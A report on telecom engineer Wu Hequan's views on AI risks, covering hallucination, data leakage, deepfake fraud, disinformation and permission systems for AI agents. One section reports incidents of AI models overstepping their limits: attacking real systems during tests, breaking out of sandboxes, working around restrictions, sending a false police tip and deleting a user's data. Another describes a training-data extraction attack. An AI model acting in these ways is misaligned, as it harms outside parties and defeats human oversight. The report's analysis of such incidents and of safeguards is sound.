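# Wu Hequan on the security risks of large AI models

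## Who is Wu Hequan, and what has he said about AI security?

Wu Hequan (邬贺铨, born 1943) is a Chinese telecommunications engineer, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and a former head of the Internet Society of China, an industry association. He made his career in optical transmission, which carries calls and data as light through glass fibre, and in broadband networks. In recent years he has also spoken about the security of artificial intelligence. His fullest statement is an interview on AI agents, excerpted in English in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026). He argues that agents can overstep their authority, expose private data and give hackers a way into other systems, so people should keep the final decision.

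Wu began studying posts and telecommunications in Wuhan in 1960 and joined a research institute of the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications in 1964. From 1969 he worked at a telecoms factory in Meishan, Sichuan, and then for eighteen years in Chongqing. He won a national science and technology prize for an optical system that ran at 155 and 622 megabits per second. It used the synchronous digital hierarchy, a standard for combining many calls and data streams into one light signal by synchronizing them to a common clock. In 1993 he became vice president and chief engineer of the Telecommunications Science and Technology Research Institute. The Academy elected him in 1999, and he was one of its vice presidents from 2002 to 2010. He became chair of the Internet Society of China in 2013 and had left the post by 2020. A biographical note in Wu and Han (2020), a page of inscriptions by senior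 scientists, listed him as an adviser to the state telecoms group China Information and Communication Technologies.

Wu is a network engineer, not a machine-learning researcher, and the remedies in his interview (access rights, logs, interface standards) are the ones a network engineer would suggest.

### What an academician's remarks count for

"Academician" (*yuanshi*) is the highest title China gives an engineer, and holders keep it for life. Because of the title, journalists ask academicians for interviews on subjects well outside their original specialty, and conference organisers put them on the opening programme. Wu also served two terms on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the state but does not legislate.

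Wu's remarks are advice, not law or official policy, so no company has to build the permission system for agents that he recommends. *Challenges on Public Security System in AI Era* (Cao, Sheng and Li, 2025), the preface to a journal issue on AI and public security, shows fairly plainly that the Communist Party makes the decisions and academicians advise on how to carry them out. It starts from a decision of the Party's Central Committee to set up a system of AI oversight, then presents the issue as scholars' ideas on how to do it. Li Guojie, a member of the same academy as Wu, guided the project. The government's own position appears in documents such as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which calls on all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security".

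China Daily printed the interview with a note that the views do not necessarily represent its own. Newspapers routinely attach such notes to opinion pieces, so it is no sign that anyone disapproved. The Academy filed the interview under press coverage on its website, so its inclusion there is not an endorsement. Wu's statements are good evidence of what a senior, well-connected engineer thinks worth saying in public, but much weaker evidence of what Beijing will do.

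### Large models, agents and *anquan*

A large model (*da moxing* in Chinese) is a big neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers tuned on vast quantities of data. The usual example is the language model behind a chatbot. In training, it repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers whenever the prediction is poor. In use, it computes how likely each possible next fragment is, adds one of them to the text and repeats the process. Wu is referring to this process when he describes large models as systems that "generate the most probable outputs". Other large models produce images, sound or video. *Large Models, Both Good and Evil* (2024), the preface to a Chinese journal's special issue on large models and security, compares large models to the databases of the previous computing era, as a common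 base on which other people build their applications.

AI agents are one of the things people build on that base. *Security Challenges of AI Agents and Recommended Responses* (Yang, 2024) cites an international standard that defines an agent as anything automated that perceives its surroundings, reacts to them and acts in pursuit of its goals, which is so broad that a thermostat comes close to qualifying. Engineers now usually mean a system, made possible by language models, that can reason, plan, use software tools and interact, as *Towards Trustworthy Swarm Intelligence and AI Agents* (Yan, Xie and colleagues) describes. If someone asks how to get to Shanghai on Friday, a chatbot will list some trains, while an agent with access to a calendar, a booking site and a bank card can buy the ticket. An agent's mistake may therefore take effect immediately, as a purchase or a deleted file, whereas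 a chatbot's mistake does nothing until somebody acts on it.

The industry's attention has also shifted from large models to agents. Mi Xingang (2026), in *Deploying AI in the physical world poses new challenges*, counts this shift among the major themes of that July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In his March interview, Wu had already described agents as the answer to some weaknesses of large models and as a new source of risk.

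The remaining term is a matter of translation. English writers on AI tend to use "safety" for the absence of accidental harm and "security" for protection against attackers. Chinese has one ordinary word for both, *anquan*, so the translator has to choose. Two papers in the Academy's journal suggest how loose the choice can be. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Li, Qi and Fang) share two authors, and both have *anquan* in their Chinese titles, but it is translated as "security" in the first and "safety" in the second.

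The word also covers communities that hardly overlap in English. *Anquan* appears in the Chinese names of both the trade gathering that China Daily (2025) calls the Internet Security Conference and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and other prominent computer scientists discuss the gravest dangers of AI. The fifth of these dialogues, held in London in April 2026, dealt with AI-driven cyberattacks and the spread of techniques for biological misuse, according to *Preventing Large-Scale Harm to Society from AI-Driven Attacks*, by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026). An English speaker might well call both of these security issues. The word also extends to national security, *guojia anquan*, in which People's Daily's *Safeguarding High-Quality AI Development with High-Level Security* (2026) treats AI as a key variable.

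Chinese writers can still distinguish safety from security by adding a qualifier to *anquan*, as in *wangluo anquan* (network security) or *shuju anquan* (data security). Jia and colleagues separate risks that arise inside the model from risks that arise in its application, and use *anquan* in both labels. Without a qualifier, the word can mean either safety or security. In the English text of his interview, Wu warns of a "systemic security risk", but the translator's choice of "security" does not show that he was excluding safety.

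### The record, 2019 to 2026

The only dated records of Wu's statements are translated excerpts from one interview and a handful of press reports on his speeches. No full text of any of the speeches has been found.

Wu's comments on AI security start with a remark at a big data exhibition, which China Daily's *Expert opinion voiced at big data expo* paraphrased in two sentences under a photograph on 29 May 2019. He said that analysing large amounts of data helps defenders spot threats over a wider area and catch new features of network attacks. He added that big data should work in tandem with AI and the internet of things (networked devices and sensors) to protect information. The reasoning is sound enough, because a traditional defence compares files or traffic with a list of known attacks and so tends to miss new ones, while a system with records from many networks can learn what is normal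 and flag what departs from it.

Later industry figures are consistent with the 2019 remark. In Qi-Anxin's *2024 Beijing Cyber Security Conference Special Issue* (2024), the security company's president reports a test of its AI virus detector on more than 1.32 million samples. The detector caught 97.9 per cent of them, 4.13 percentage points more than the conventional engine, and its false-alarm rate was 0.009 per cent, against 0.04 per cent for the conventional engine. Qi-Anxin sells security products and reported its own test, so these figures are better evidence of what is possible than of what a typical customer gets. The two sentences from 2019 present AI only as a tool for defence and do not mention it as a source of danger.

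Wu's tone was darker four years later, when he spoke on 9 August 2023 at the opening of the eleventh Internet Security Conference, of which he was honorary chair. Ma Jun (2023) covered the event for the *Global Times* in *11th Internet Security Conference Opens*, quoting Wu directly once and otherwise paraphrasing him. Wu applied to digital security a proverb to the effect that when virtue grows by a foot, the devil grows by ten. He thought traditional protection relied on separate pieces of hardware that worked poorly together, and that security companies should provide it as a cloud service instead. He was also enthusiastic about AI, which he expected to change how people produce and consume digital content.

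In that article, the warnings about generative AI closest to this report's subject come from people other than Wu Hequan. Shang Bing, his successor at the Internet Society of China, listed data leakage, false information and algorithmic discrimination. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, talked about ChatGPT making things up. Wu Jiangxing (邬江兴), who described neural networks as black boxes, is easy to confuse with Wu Hequan because they share a surname and are academicians of the same academy.

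AntTech's *Key Insights from Wang Weiqiang's Speech on Large-Model Security* could mislead readers in the same way. The post lists Wu Hequan among those attending an AI Innovation and Governance Conference in Guangzhou on 19 December, but reports nothing he said. Its points about hallucinations, data leakage and bias come from the speech by Wang Weiqiang, chief scientist of Ant Group's security lab. The post gives no year, but 2023 looks like the earliest plausible date because Wang was presenting a finished suite of defences for large models. Wu's attendance is evidence that he moved in these circles, but not of what he thought.

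There is almost no record of Wu discussing AI security in 2024 and 2025. Qi-Anxin's special issue names the speakers at the two main sessions of the Beijing Cyber Security Conference in June 2024. Two academicians, Gao Wen and Jiang Changjun, gave keynote speeches at the opening, but Wu is not listed for either session. He may still have spoken at one of the conference's more than twenty smaller forums, which included one on internet innovation and development, a subject that would have suited him. There are also no known reports of him discussing AI risk at the China Internet Conference or the World Internet Conference since 2023. The gap more likely reflects missing coverage than silence on his part. Reporters covered at least four of his speeches between the end of June and the end of November 2026, when he was 83, so he was probably also giving speeches at 81.

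Wu gave the interview to *China Economic Times*, a Chinese newspaper, on a date not given in the English version. The Academy's website dates the excerpts 1 March 2026, and *China Daily* printed them the next day on page 9. They are about six hundred words long and cover the limits of large models, the uses and dangers of agents, and the safeguards Wu wants.

This is easily the best source for his views, but it has three weaknesses. The text is a translation, and no Chinese original has surfaced to check it against. It is also a selection, so a subject may be missing because an editor cut it, not because Wu was indifferent to it. Finally, it omits the interviewer's questions and runs the excerpts together as a continuous essay, so readers can't tell which topics Wu raised himself and which he was asked about. His position on the main points is still clear, but the text can't support conclusions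 that depend on a single word or an omission.

After March, Wu returned to the subjects of networks and industry, with security as one concern among several. *Industry Enters the Stage of the Agent-Based Industrial Internet* (Cheng Zijiao, 2026) reports on his address to the Industrial Internet Conference on 30 June 2026. He named three bottlenecks for agents in factories: the small computers that run machines lack processing power, different makers' agents have no common standard for working together, and industrial control requires certainty while AI inference involves chance. He urged the industry to keep control systems securely isolated and to introduce groups of cooperating agents step by step. Cheng's account, published the same day, is a summary without quotations, but it shows Wu returning to the interview's themes before an audience of manufacturers.

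His keynote that August, at a conference on basic internet resources, was about the addresses and domain names that agents will need. *With the Rise of AI, the Time Is Right for Innovation in Basic Internet Resources* (Chen Haoxing, 2026), a summary of the talk for China News Service, lists security as one of five criteria for such resources, along with uniqueness, fairness, convenience and room to grow. Security in this talk is a property of the internet's addressing system and has little to do with how a model behaves.

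On 16 October, Wu spoke in Nanjing on the evolution of internet architecture. Chen Shiyi (2026) covered the event for the telecoms news site C114 in *The Age of Agents Forces the Internet's Architecture to Evolve*. In late November, Wu was at a conference on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. *Future 6G Traffic Growth Will Come Mainly from Changes in Terminals* (2026), a brief item in East Money, reports his prediction that immersive devices and machines will drive traffic growth more than phones will. It does not mention AI risk.

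## What does Wu say about fabricated output, leakage, fraud and deepfakes, and is he right?

In his known statements, Wu addresses fabricated output directly but discusses data leakage only in connection with AI agents. There is no known dated statement by him on fraud, disinformation or deepfakes. He is right that large models make things up and that careless handling of data exposes private information, but his explanation of why models make things up is incomplete.

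### Fabricated output

In the interview excerpted by China Daily, Wu links hallucination (fluent output that is false or has no basis in the model's sources) to the way large models work, which is that they compute the most probable output and "lack genuine perception and understanding of the physical world".

An invented example shows how the most probable output can be false. Suppose a county has a famous bridge, built by an engineer called Chen, and an obscure one, built by a mason called Zhao. Hundreds of web pages mention Chen alongside the county and the word "bridge", and one page mentions Zhao. When someone asks a model who built the obscure bridge, it gives "Chen" a probability of 55 per cent, "Zhao" 25 per cent and other names the remaining 20 per cent. If the software always takes the most likely word, it will wrongly answer "Chen" every time. This error doesn't require a malfunction,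 because Chen is the usual name in texts that resemble the question.

Most chatbots draw each word at random according to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Yu Guoming, Jin Liping and Su Fang (2026), in *Manifestations, Disputed Effects and Potential Value of Large Model Hallucination*, suggest using this setting to trade accuracy against creativity. This works if the most likely answer is true. In the bridge example, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 makes the wrong answer more likely, raising "Chen" from 55 to 78 per cent and cutting "Zhao" from 25 to 16.

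One wrong word also leads to others, because the model goes on choosing words that are likely to follow it. Shi Lin, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, explained this at a seminar that Ma Jun reported in *AI Hallucinations: How Can They Be Solved?* Once the model has written "Chen", the most likely continuation is Chen's dates and training, which are correct for Chen but irrelevant to the bridge. Shi added that the model does not correct itself. This is too strong for newer models that work through a problem before answering, since they sometimes catch mistakes as they work.

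Wu does not explain why developers have not trained the fault away. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues offer a two-part explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The first part concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern can predict. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

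The second part concerns benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20 per cent sure would therefore average 0.2 points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. Developers tune models to do well on such tests, so they end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1−t) points for each error. With a threshold of 75 per cent, an error loses three points. Answering "Chen" at 55 per cent confidence would then earn 0.55 − 3 × 0.45, or −0.8 points on average, so "I don't know" becomes the better answer.

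On this argument, a model that lacks a fact can still avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Yu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They attribute hallucination to the opaque and probabilistic nature of these systems, consider it hard to eliminate by technical means, and want tolerance for it to vary with the use. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a model that declines often enough will rarely fabricate, but people may not want to use it. How often they will accept no answer depends on whether they are drafting a story or checking a prescription.

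The most detailed Chinese comparison is *Beware of AI Talking Nonsense*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) at the University of Hong Kong, which tested 37 Chinese and American models on two kinds of question. The factual questions included traps, such as a request for a recommendation from a user unhappy with the iPhone they had in 2000. There was no iPhone in 2000, but one model suggested an "iPhone 2 (2001)" and an "iPhone Nano (2005)". The faithfulness questions tested whether a model kept to its instructions or to a supplied text, for example by asking for a short piece in which the character for "tree" appears exactly three times. Each model's final score is the average of its factual and faithfulness marks.

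| Rank | Model | Factual | Faithfulness | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5 (thinking) | 72 | 100 | 86 |
| 2 | GPT-5 (automatic) | 68 | 100 | 84 |
| 3 | Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 73 | 92 | 83 |
| 7 | Doubao 1.5 Pro | 57 | 88 | 73 |
| 14 | DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 80 | 65 |
| 20 | DeepSeek-R1 | 52 | 68 | 60 |
| 37 | Spark 4.0 Ultra | 19 | 64 | 41 |

ByteDance's Doubao was the best Chinese model. No model reached 75 on facts, although three (both versions of GPT-5 and OpenAI's older o3) had perfect scores for faithfulness.

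Small gaps in this ranking mean little, because a single question may be worth two points in the final score. Every faithfulness score is a multiple of four, as it would be if 25 questions were marked right or wrong. The marking scheme also gives no separate credit for "I don't know", a practice that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, generally hallucinate less, but their own scores are mixed. Claude 4 Opus gained three points with its thinking mode on, but Grok 3 lost seven, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored five points below the ordinary V3. R1 did slightly better than V3 on facts and much worse on faithfulness. Cao and colleagues cite a separate measurement by the company Vectara that put R1's hallucination rate at 14.3 per cent. Vectara also found R1 worse than V3.

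All these models are now more than a year old. *Humanity's First Exam*, a newer test by Kelly and colleagues at Google (November 2026), has 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86 per cent. The test measures errors in general, not only fabrication, but it suggests that the problem is now reliability, since a model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong when the question is repeated or slightly reworded.

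Wu's remark covered both perception and understanding, and the same test supports him on perception. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, so the percentage describes this test and not everyday use.

Wu's remark about understanding is harder to defend if it is extended beyond the physical world. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem is an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. A system that predicts likely text can evidently produce long,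 correct and original arguments. Wu spoke only of the physical world, however, and a proof in algebra doesn't show whether a model can judge if a cup will fall off a table.

Hallucination need not come from a lack of understanding. A student who understands chemistry well will still guess at a date in an exam that has no penalty for wrong answers. Wu's other point, that agents become more accurate by consulting outside databases, fits the Hong Kong results better. Given a reliable document, a model can answer by keeping to the text, and most models do that better than they recall facts. The benefit disappears if the document is false, and Wu warns that agents have no effective way to check what they absorb.

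### Data leakage

Wu warns that agents have deep access to users' behaviour and private information, which poor data management can easily expose. He does not discuss leakage from the model itself, which can happen without a break-in.

A model may reproduce an unusual string exactly, such as an email signature with a phone number, if the string appears many times in its training text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) list the disclosure of confidential training data as a risk in *On large language models safety, security, and privacy*. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this kind of leak in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. Eventually the model stopped repeating the word and began to output passages from its training text, and the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages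 for about $200. Such leaks are hard to fix because a company can delete a customer's record from a database but has no comparably simple way to delete it from a trained model.

Stored conversations are a more ordinary problem, because people paste contracts, medical questions and source code into chatbots and the operator keeps the logs. An intruder who gets into the logs can read everything in them without using the model. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and the secret keys that programs use to identify themselves to one another.

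Faults in the surrounding software can cause such exposure. NSFOCUS's *The Invisible Battlefield Behind LLM Security Crisis* counts five major breaches involving language models in January and February 2025, which exposed chat histories, keys and login credentials. NSFOCUS sells security services and has an interest in alarming its readers, but its explanation is plausible: many companies had begun to run open models on their own machines. This keeps conversations away from an outside supplier but leaves the company responsible for securing the server.

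In a 2025 public test of Chinese large-model products, invited outside security researchers found 281 vulnerabilities. Of these, 177 (63 per cent) were specific to large models, so the other 104 were of a kind any software might have. The count doesn't measure leaks or the severity of each vulnerability, but it suggests that good conventional security, which Wu's phrase about data management seems to describe, would deal with only part of the problem.

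### Fraud and deepfakes

Deepfakes are deceptive images, audio or video made with AI. They are a case of misuse, because the harm comes from the person using the model, which may work as its developer intended.

In China in 2023, fraudsters used AI to take 4.3 million yuan from a company owner in ten minutes, Chen Bing reported in *Why Does AI Fraud Succeed So Often?* (Xinmin Weekly, 2023). According to police in Baotou, the owner received a video call from someone with a friend's face and voice, who asked to pass a bid deposit through his company's account. He discovered the fraud when he contacted the real friend. The bank stopped about 3.37 million yuan of the money.

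Xiao Zihao, a co-founder of the AI company RealAI, told Chen that a fraudster can either play a face-swapped video prepared in advance or swap the face during the call. The live version is more dangerous because the fraudster can answer the victim's questions. According to Cao and colleagues, a simple face swap needs only one photograph, a live one needs five to ten photographs from different angles, and a talking double needs 10 to 20 seconds of video.

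Larger organisations are vulnerable too. In February 2024 Hong Kong police disclosed that fraudsters had impersonated a multinational's chief financial officer in a video meeting and obtained HK$200 million. The company was the engineering firm Arup. Colman (2025), in *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive*, gives the loss as $25.5 million. Colman runs a company that sells deepfake detection, but the loss is not in dispute.

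Blackmailers can use deepfakes without ever talking to the victim. Xiao Xinguang, chairman of the security company Antiy, told Guo Yuandan in the interview *Colleagues Blackmailed with AI Deepfakes* that two of his colleagues were interviewed on a television programme in 2025, then received face-swapped images of themselves with a demand for money. He and his staff worked out that the gang followed news programmes, gathered information about the people who appeared, found their contact details and sent each of them a forgery. Cao and colleagues recount that in South Korea in 2024, people used Telegram to share fake sexual images of victims from more than 500 schools. Many of the known offenders were minors using publicly available tools.

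The statistics are weaker evidence than the cases, partly because they come from companies that sell protection. Cao and colleagues cite a finding by Qi-Anxin that AI-based forgery fraud rose by 3,000 per cent in 2023, and a survey of some 7,000 people by the antivirus company McAfee in which 10 per cent had encountered an AI voice scam. The 3,000 per cent rise is hard to interpret without the starting number, and neither figure shows what share of fraud in China involves deepfakes. Concern does extend beyond security vendors, however. Zhao Liang (2026) reports in *From "Fastening the Seat Belt" to "People First"* that the chairman of the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, warned at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026 that AI was giving fraudsters advanced tools.

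### Disinformation and persuasion

AI makes false political material cheap to produce, but the material has an effect only if people see and believe it. Cao and colleagues say that a fake recording about election rigging, released before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, had a drastic effect on the vote. That claim goes beyond the evidence, since nobody has shown how many votes the recording changed. Fudan University raises a different concern in a discussion of deepfakes in European elections, which is that falsehoods often spread faster than fact-checkers work.

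Two influence campaigns that OpenAI described in October 2026 illustrate how much such operations still depend on older methods. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, published that month by The Record, describes a Russian operation that ran a front research centre in Latin America with apparently unwitting local staff. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators' AI-written social media comments appeared to attract little attention. In both campaigns, the forgeries spread furthest when they carried the name of a credible-looking institution or journalist.

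Experiments on AI persuasion have had mixed results. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested covert persuasion with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

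Open conversation with a chatbot is therefore the more worrying tool, at least for now, though it is also easier to notice. A campaign has to get people to talk to its chatbot, which is harder than filling a comment section. Experiments with recruited participants avoid that difficulty.

### What China's rules require, and what labels can do

China regulates this area through three sets of rules. The first took effect in January 2023 and covers "deep synthesis", the legal term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, audio or video. Providers must verify their users' identities and conspicuously label realistic material that might confuse the public. Providers of tools that edit faces or voices must also prompt users to tell the person depicted and obtain that person's separate consent.

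The interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to take effective steps to make output more accurate, which addresses hallucination, but they set no permitted error rate. They also bar providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping users' inputs. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register. According to Lin Di (2025) in *Experts Debate Cybersecurity in the AI Age*, Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, said in June 2025 that more than 400 large models had registered.

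The labelling measures, in force since September 2025, are more specific. Providers must add a visible or audible label to generated content and a hidden one to the file's metadata. The hidden label identifies the provider and gives the content a reference number. Platforms must check the metadata and warn users about AI-generated content. If a platform finds no label but detects signs of AI generation, it must mark the item as suspected AI content. No one may maliciously remove or forge a label. A user may ask for content without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

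These rules work well enough for people who are not trying to deceive. Someone who posts an AI-made video as a joke will usually leave the label in place, so later viewers will know that AI made it. Labels also help investigators. Cao and colleagues want hidden watermarks to carry the model's type and the user's identity so that police can trace a harmful file to its maker, but the same watermark would also identify someone who made a harmless satire.

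A determined fraudster can avoid all this. Taking a screenshot or re-recording a video discards the metadata, and cropping removes a caption. The fraudster can also use an open model, whose files anyone may download and alter. Zhao reported that Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, acknowledged at Wuzhen that a developer cannot recall an open model after release and that outsiders may bypass its safeguards. Wide labelling might even help the fraudster a little if people come to assume that unlabelled content is real.

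Cao and colleagues identify serious limits in the detection software meant to catch what labels miss. A detector trained on the output of known models may fail on the output of a new one. Forgers can compress a video to destroy the traces a detector relies on, or have a private model reword a text. Detectors also can't tell fraud from legitimate use, because a film studio and a criminal may use the same algorithm. A platform that flags all synthetic material will therefore flag a great deal of harmless work.

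The largest gap is the private video call. The labelling rules depend on a provider adding the label and a platform checking it, but the fraudster in the Baotou case needed neither to cooperate. Cao and colleagues point to detectors that run on the recipient's phone or computer and warn them during the call, which would at least cover private calls. Ringing the friend back on a known number before sending the money would also have worked, and it does not depend on keeping up with the latest model.

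## What safeguards does Wu propose, and would they work?

Wu wants developers and users to limit what an AI agent may do, record its actions, expand its authority gradually and leave final decisions to people. He also recommends using AI to defend networks, adopting common protocols between agents and writing clearer rules on consent. Most of these measures would reduce harm if ordinary software enforced them from outside the model. They would be much weaker if they relied on the agent to obey written instructions, or on a person to read every log and weigh every request.

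### Why agents help and how they fail

In the March 2026 interview excerpted by China Daily, Wu says agents can partly make up for the weaknesses of large models, which he thinks struggle with practical industrial work. An agent can attempt a task, record which approach worked and avoid repeating a mistake. It can also query databases and other models. Wu would leave high-level decisions to people and give agents the repetitive work.

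Wu sorts the dangers into three groups. First, agents can take in false information and reason badly from it, and agents working together may make conflicting decisions or compete for resources. Second, an agent may exceed its authority by acting without approval, and liability is hard to assign because the cause may lie in the model's training, the tools, the agent's memory or an ambiguous instruction. Third, hackers who take over an agent gain access to the apps, databases and tools it can reach, and poor data management can reveal the information it holds about its user.

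Wu returned to the subject in November, in comments to Cui Shuang (2026) for *Agent Interconnection Now Has a Self-Discipline Pact*. He said that one session on the traditional internet makes one connection, whereas an agent may keep calling on tools, other models and other agents throughout a task.

Small faults add up over such a chain. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and errors are independent, its chance of completing a 30-step task without a mistake is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, the chance is 74 per cent. To complete 95 per cent of such tasks without a mistake, the agent would have to average no more than about one mistake in 600 steps.

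An agent that checks its own work, as Wu hopes, will do better than this. If it corrects nine in ten of its errors, the agent that gets 98 per cent of steps right will finish about 94 per cent of tasks without a lasting error. But an early error that it misses can spoil everything after it. An agent that misreads a date at step two may book the train, hotel and return journey for the wrong days, even if it carries out each later step correctly.

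### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents disclosed after Wu's interview support his warning about excess of authority. The most serious appear in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software that 15 real systems installed. Another recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it, assuming that the company was part of the exercise.

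Anthropic attributed this behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. The models were running without the safeguards used in released products, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

Misconfiguration does not explain every incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. *AI Security Risks Stand Out*, by Zhao Jiahong, Liu Yuan and Kong Renyuan (2026), describes a comparable failure at OpenAI,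 in which two of the company's models broke out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

All these tests measured hacking ability, so they are weak evidence of how often an office assistant will misbehave. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers more ordinary work. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when the model cannot finish a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

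A Chinese case is closer still to everyday use. Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, told a computing conference about a student who asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for risky work. The agent tried it on the student's work computer and deleted all the data there, according to Li Xinling (2026) in *How Can AI Agents Keep Within Security Boundaries?*

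### Permissions graded by risk

Wu's main remedy is a permission system. He would let agents answer simple information queries freely and set strict thresholds for anything involving money or privacy.

A trip to Shanghai shows how this could work. Chinese consumers already use agents for small purchases: in February 2026 so many people asked Alibaba's Qwen to order them milk tea, during a giveaway, that its servers crashed for a time, as Ma Jun reported in *Where Are On-Device Agents Heading?* Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a train and two nights in a hotel for no more than 3,000 yuan. The grades might look like this:

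| Action | Authority |
|---|---|
| Search for trains and hotels | The agent acts alone |
| Read the calendar | The agent acts alone, but sees only the dates of the trip |
| Send an identity number to the railway | The traveller consents, for this booking only |
| Pay | The traveller approves, up to 3,000 yuan |
| Raise the limit or add another card | Barred |

The last row follows a rule proposed by Fang Binxing, another member of Wu's academy. Song Yajuan (2026) reports in *How Should We Draw Boundaries for Agents?* that Fang would let AI use tools but never let it expand its own permissions.

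Wu does not specify what should enforce the limits, which matters more than how finely they are graded. The traveller could write "spend no more than 3,000 yuan" in the request. The model would probably comply, but it might misjudge which costs count, or accept a hotel page's claim that the traveller had agreed to an upgrade. A payment card with a 3,000-yuan limit is safer, because the bank will refuse a larger charge even if the model attempts one. Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of Ant Group, said at the conference Li covered that agents work mainly in natural language, which is too ambiguous to set precise boundaries. He considers agents clever but naive and easily misled.

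The false police tip of July 2026 shows how a written boundary can fail. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from buying anything, opening or logging in to accounts, giving out personal details and making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". On a page about an unsolved killing, the model filled in the tip form as if it were a possible witness. Any list of prohibitions is liable to have such gaps. A list of permitted actions is safer because any action its author forgot stays blocked.

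Clear instructions are still worth writing. None of the prompts in the four cybersecurity incidents stated which systems were in scope. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But the company believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, which is an argument for barriers that don't depend on the model's judgement.

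External limits do not stop an agent from using its legitimate permissions badly. It can stay within budget and still book the wrong weekend. Permissions that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that is allowed to read email and send messages can pass private emails to a stranger. Designers can grade combinations of actions as well as single actions, and can set rules such as blocking messages to new addresses once the agent has opened private mail. This will sometimes block a message the traveller wanted to send, but it protects the data even when the model has been manipulated.

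### An audit record that somebody reads

Wu proposes recording an agent's decisions, tool use and memory changes so that investigators can quickly trace a fault to the people accountable. If the Shanghai hotel is booked for the wrong night, investigators should be able to tell from the log whether the traveller gave the wrong date, the agent misread it or the hotel's system returned an error. Customers seem to want this. A hotel-robot company told Guan Jiahao (2026), for *AI Enters the Age of Agents*, that clients used to ask mainly about data leaks and now ask why the AI made a decision and whether they can trace a fault.

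Tracing a fault does not settle who is legally responsible for it. Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, argues in Li's article that an agent cannot bear legal responsibility, so the people, organisations and platforms behind it must. That leaves open how to divide responsibility among the traveller, the developer and the hotel.

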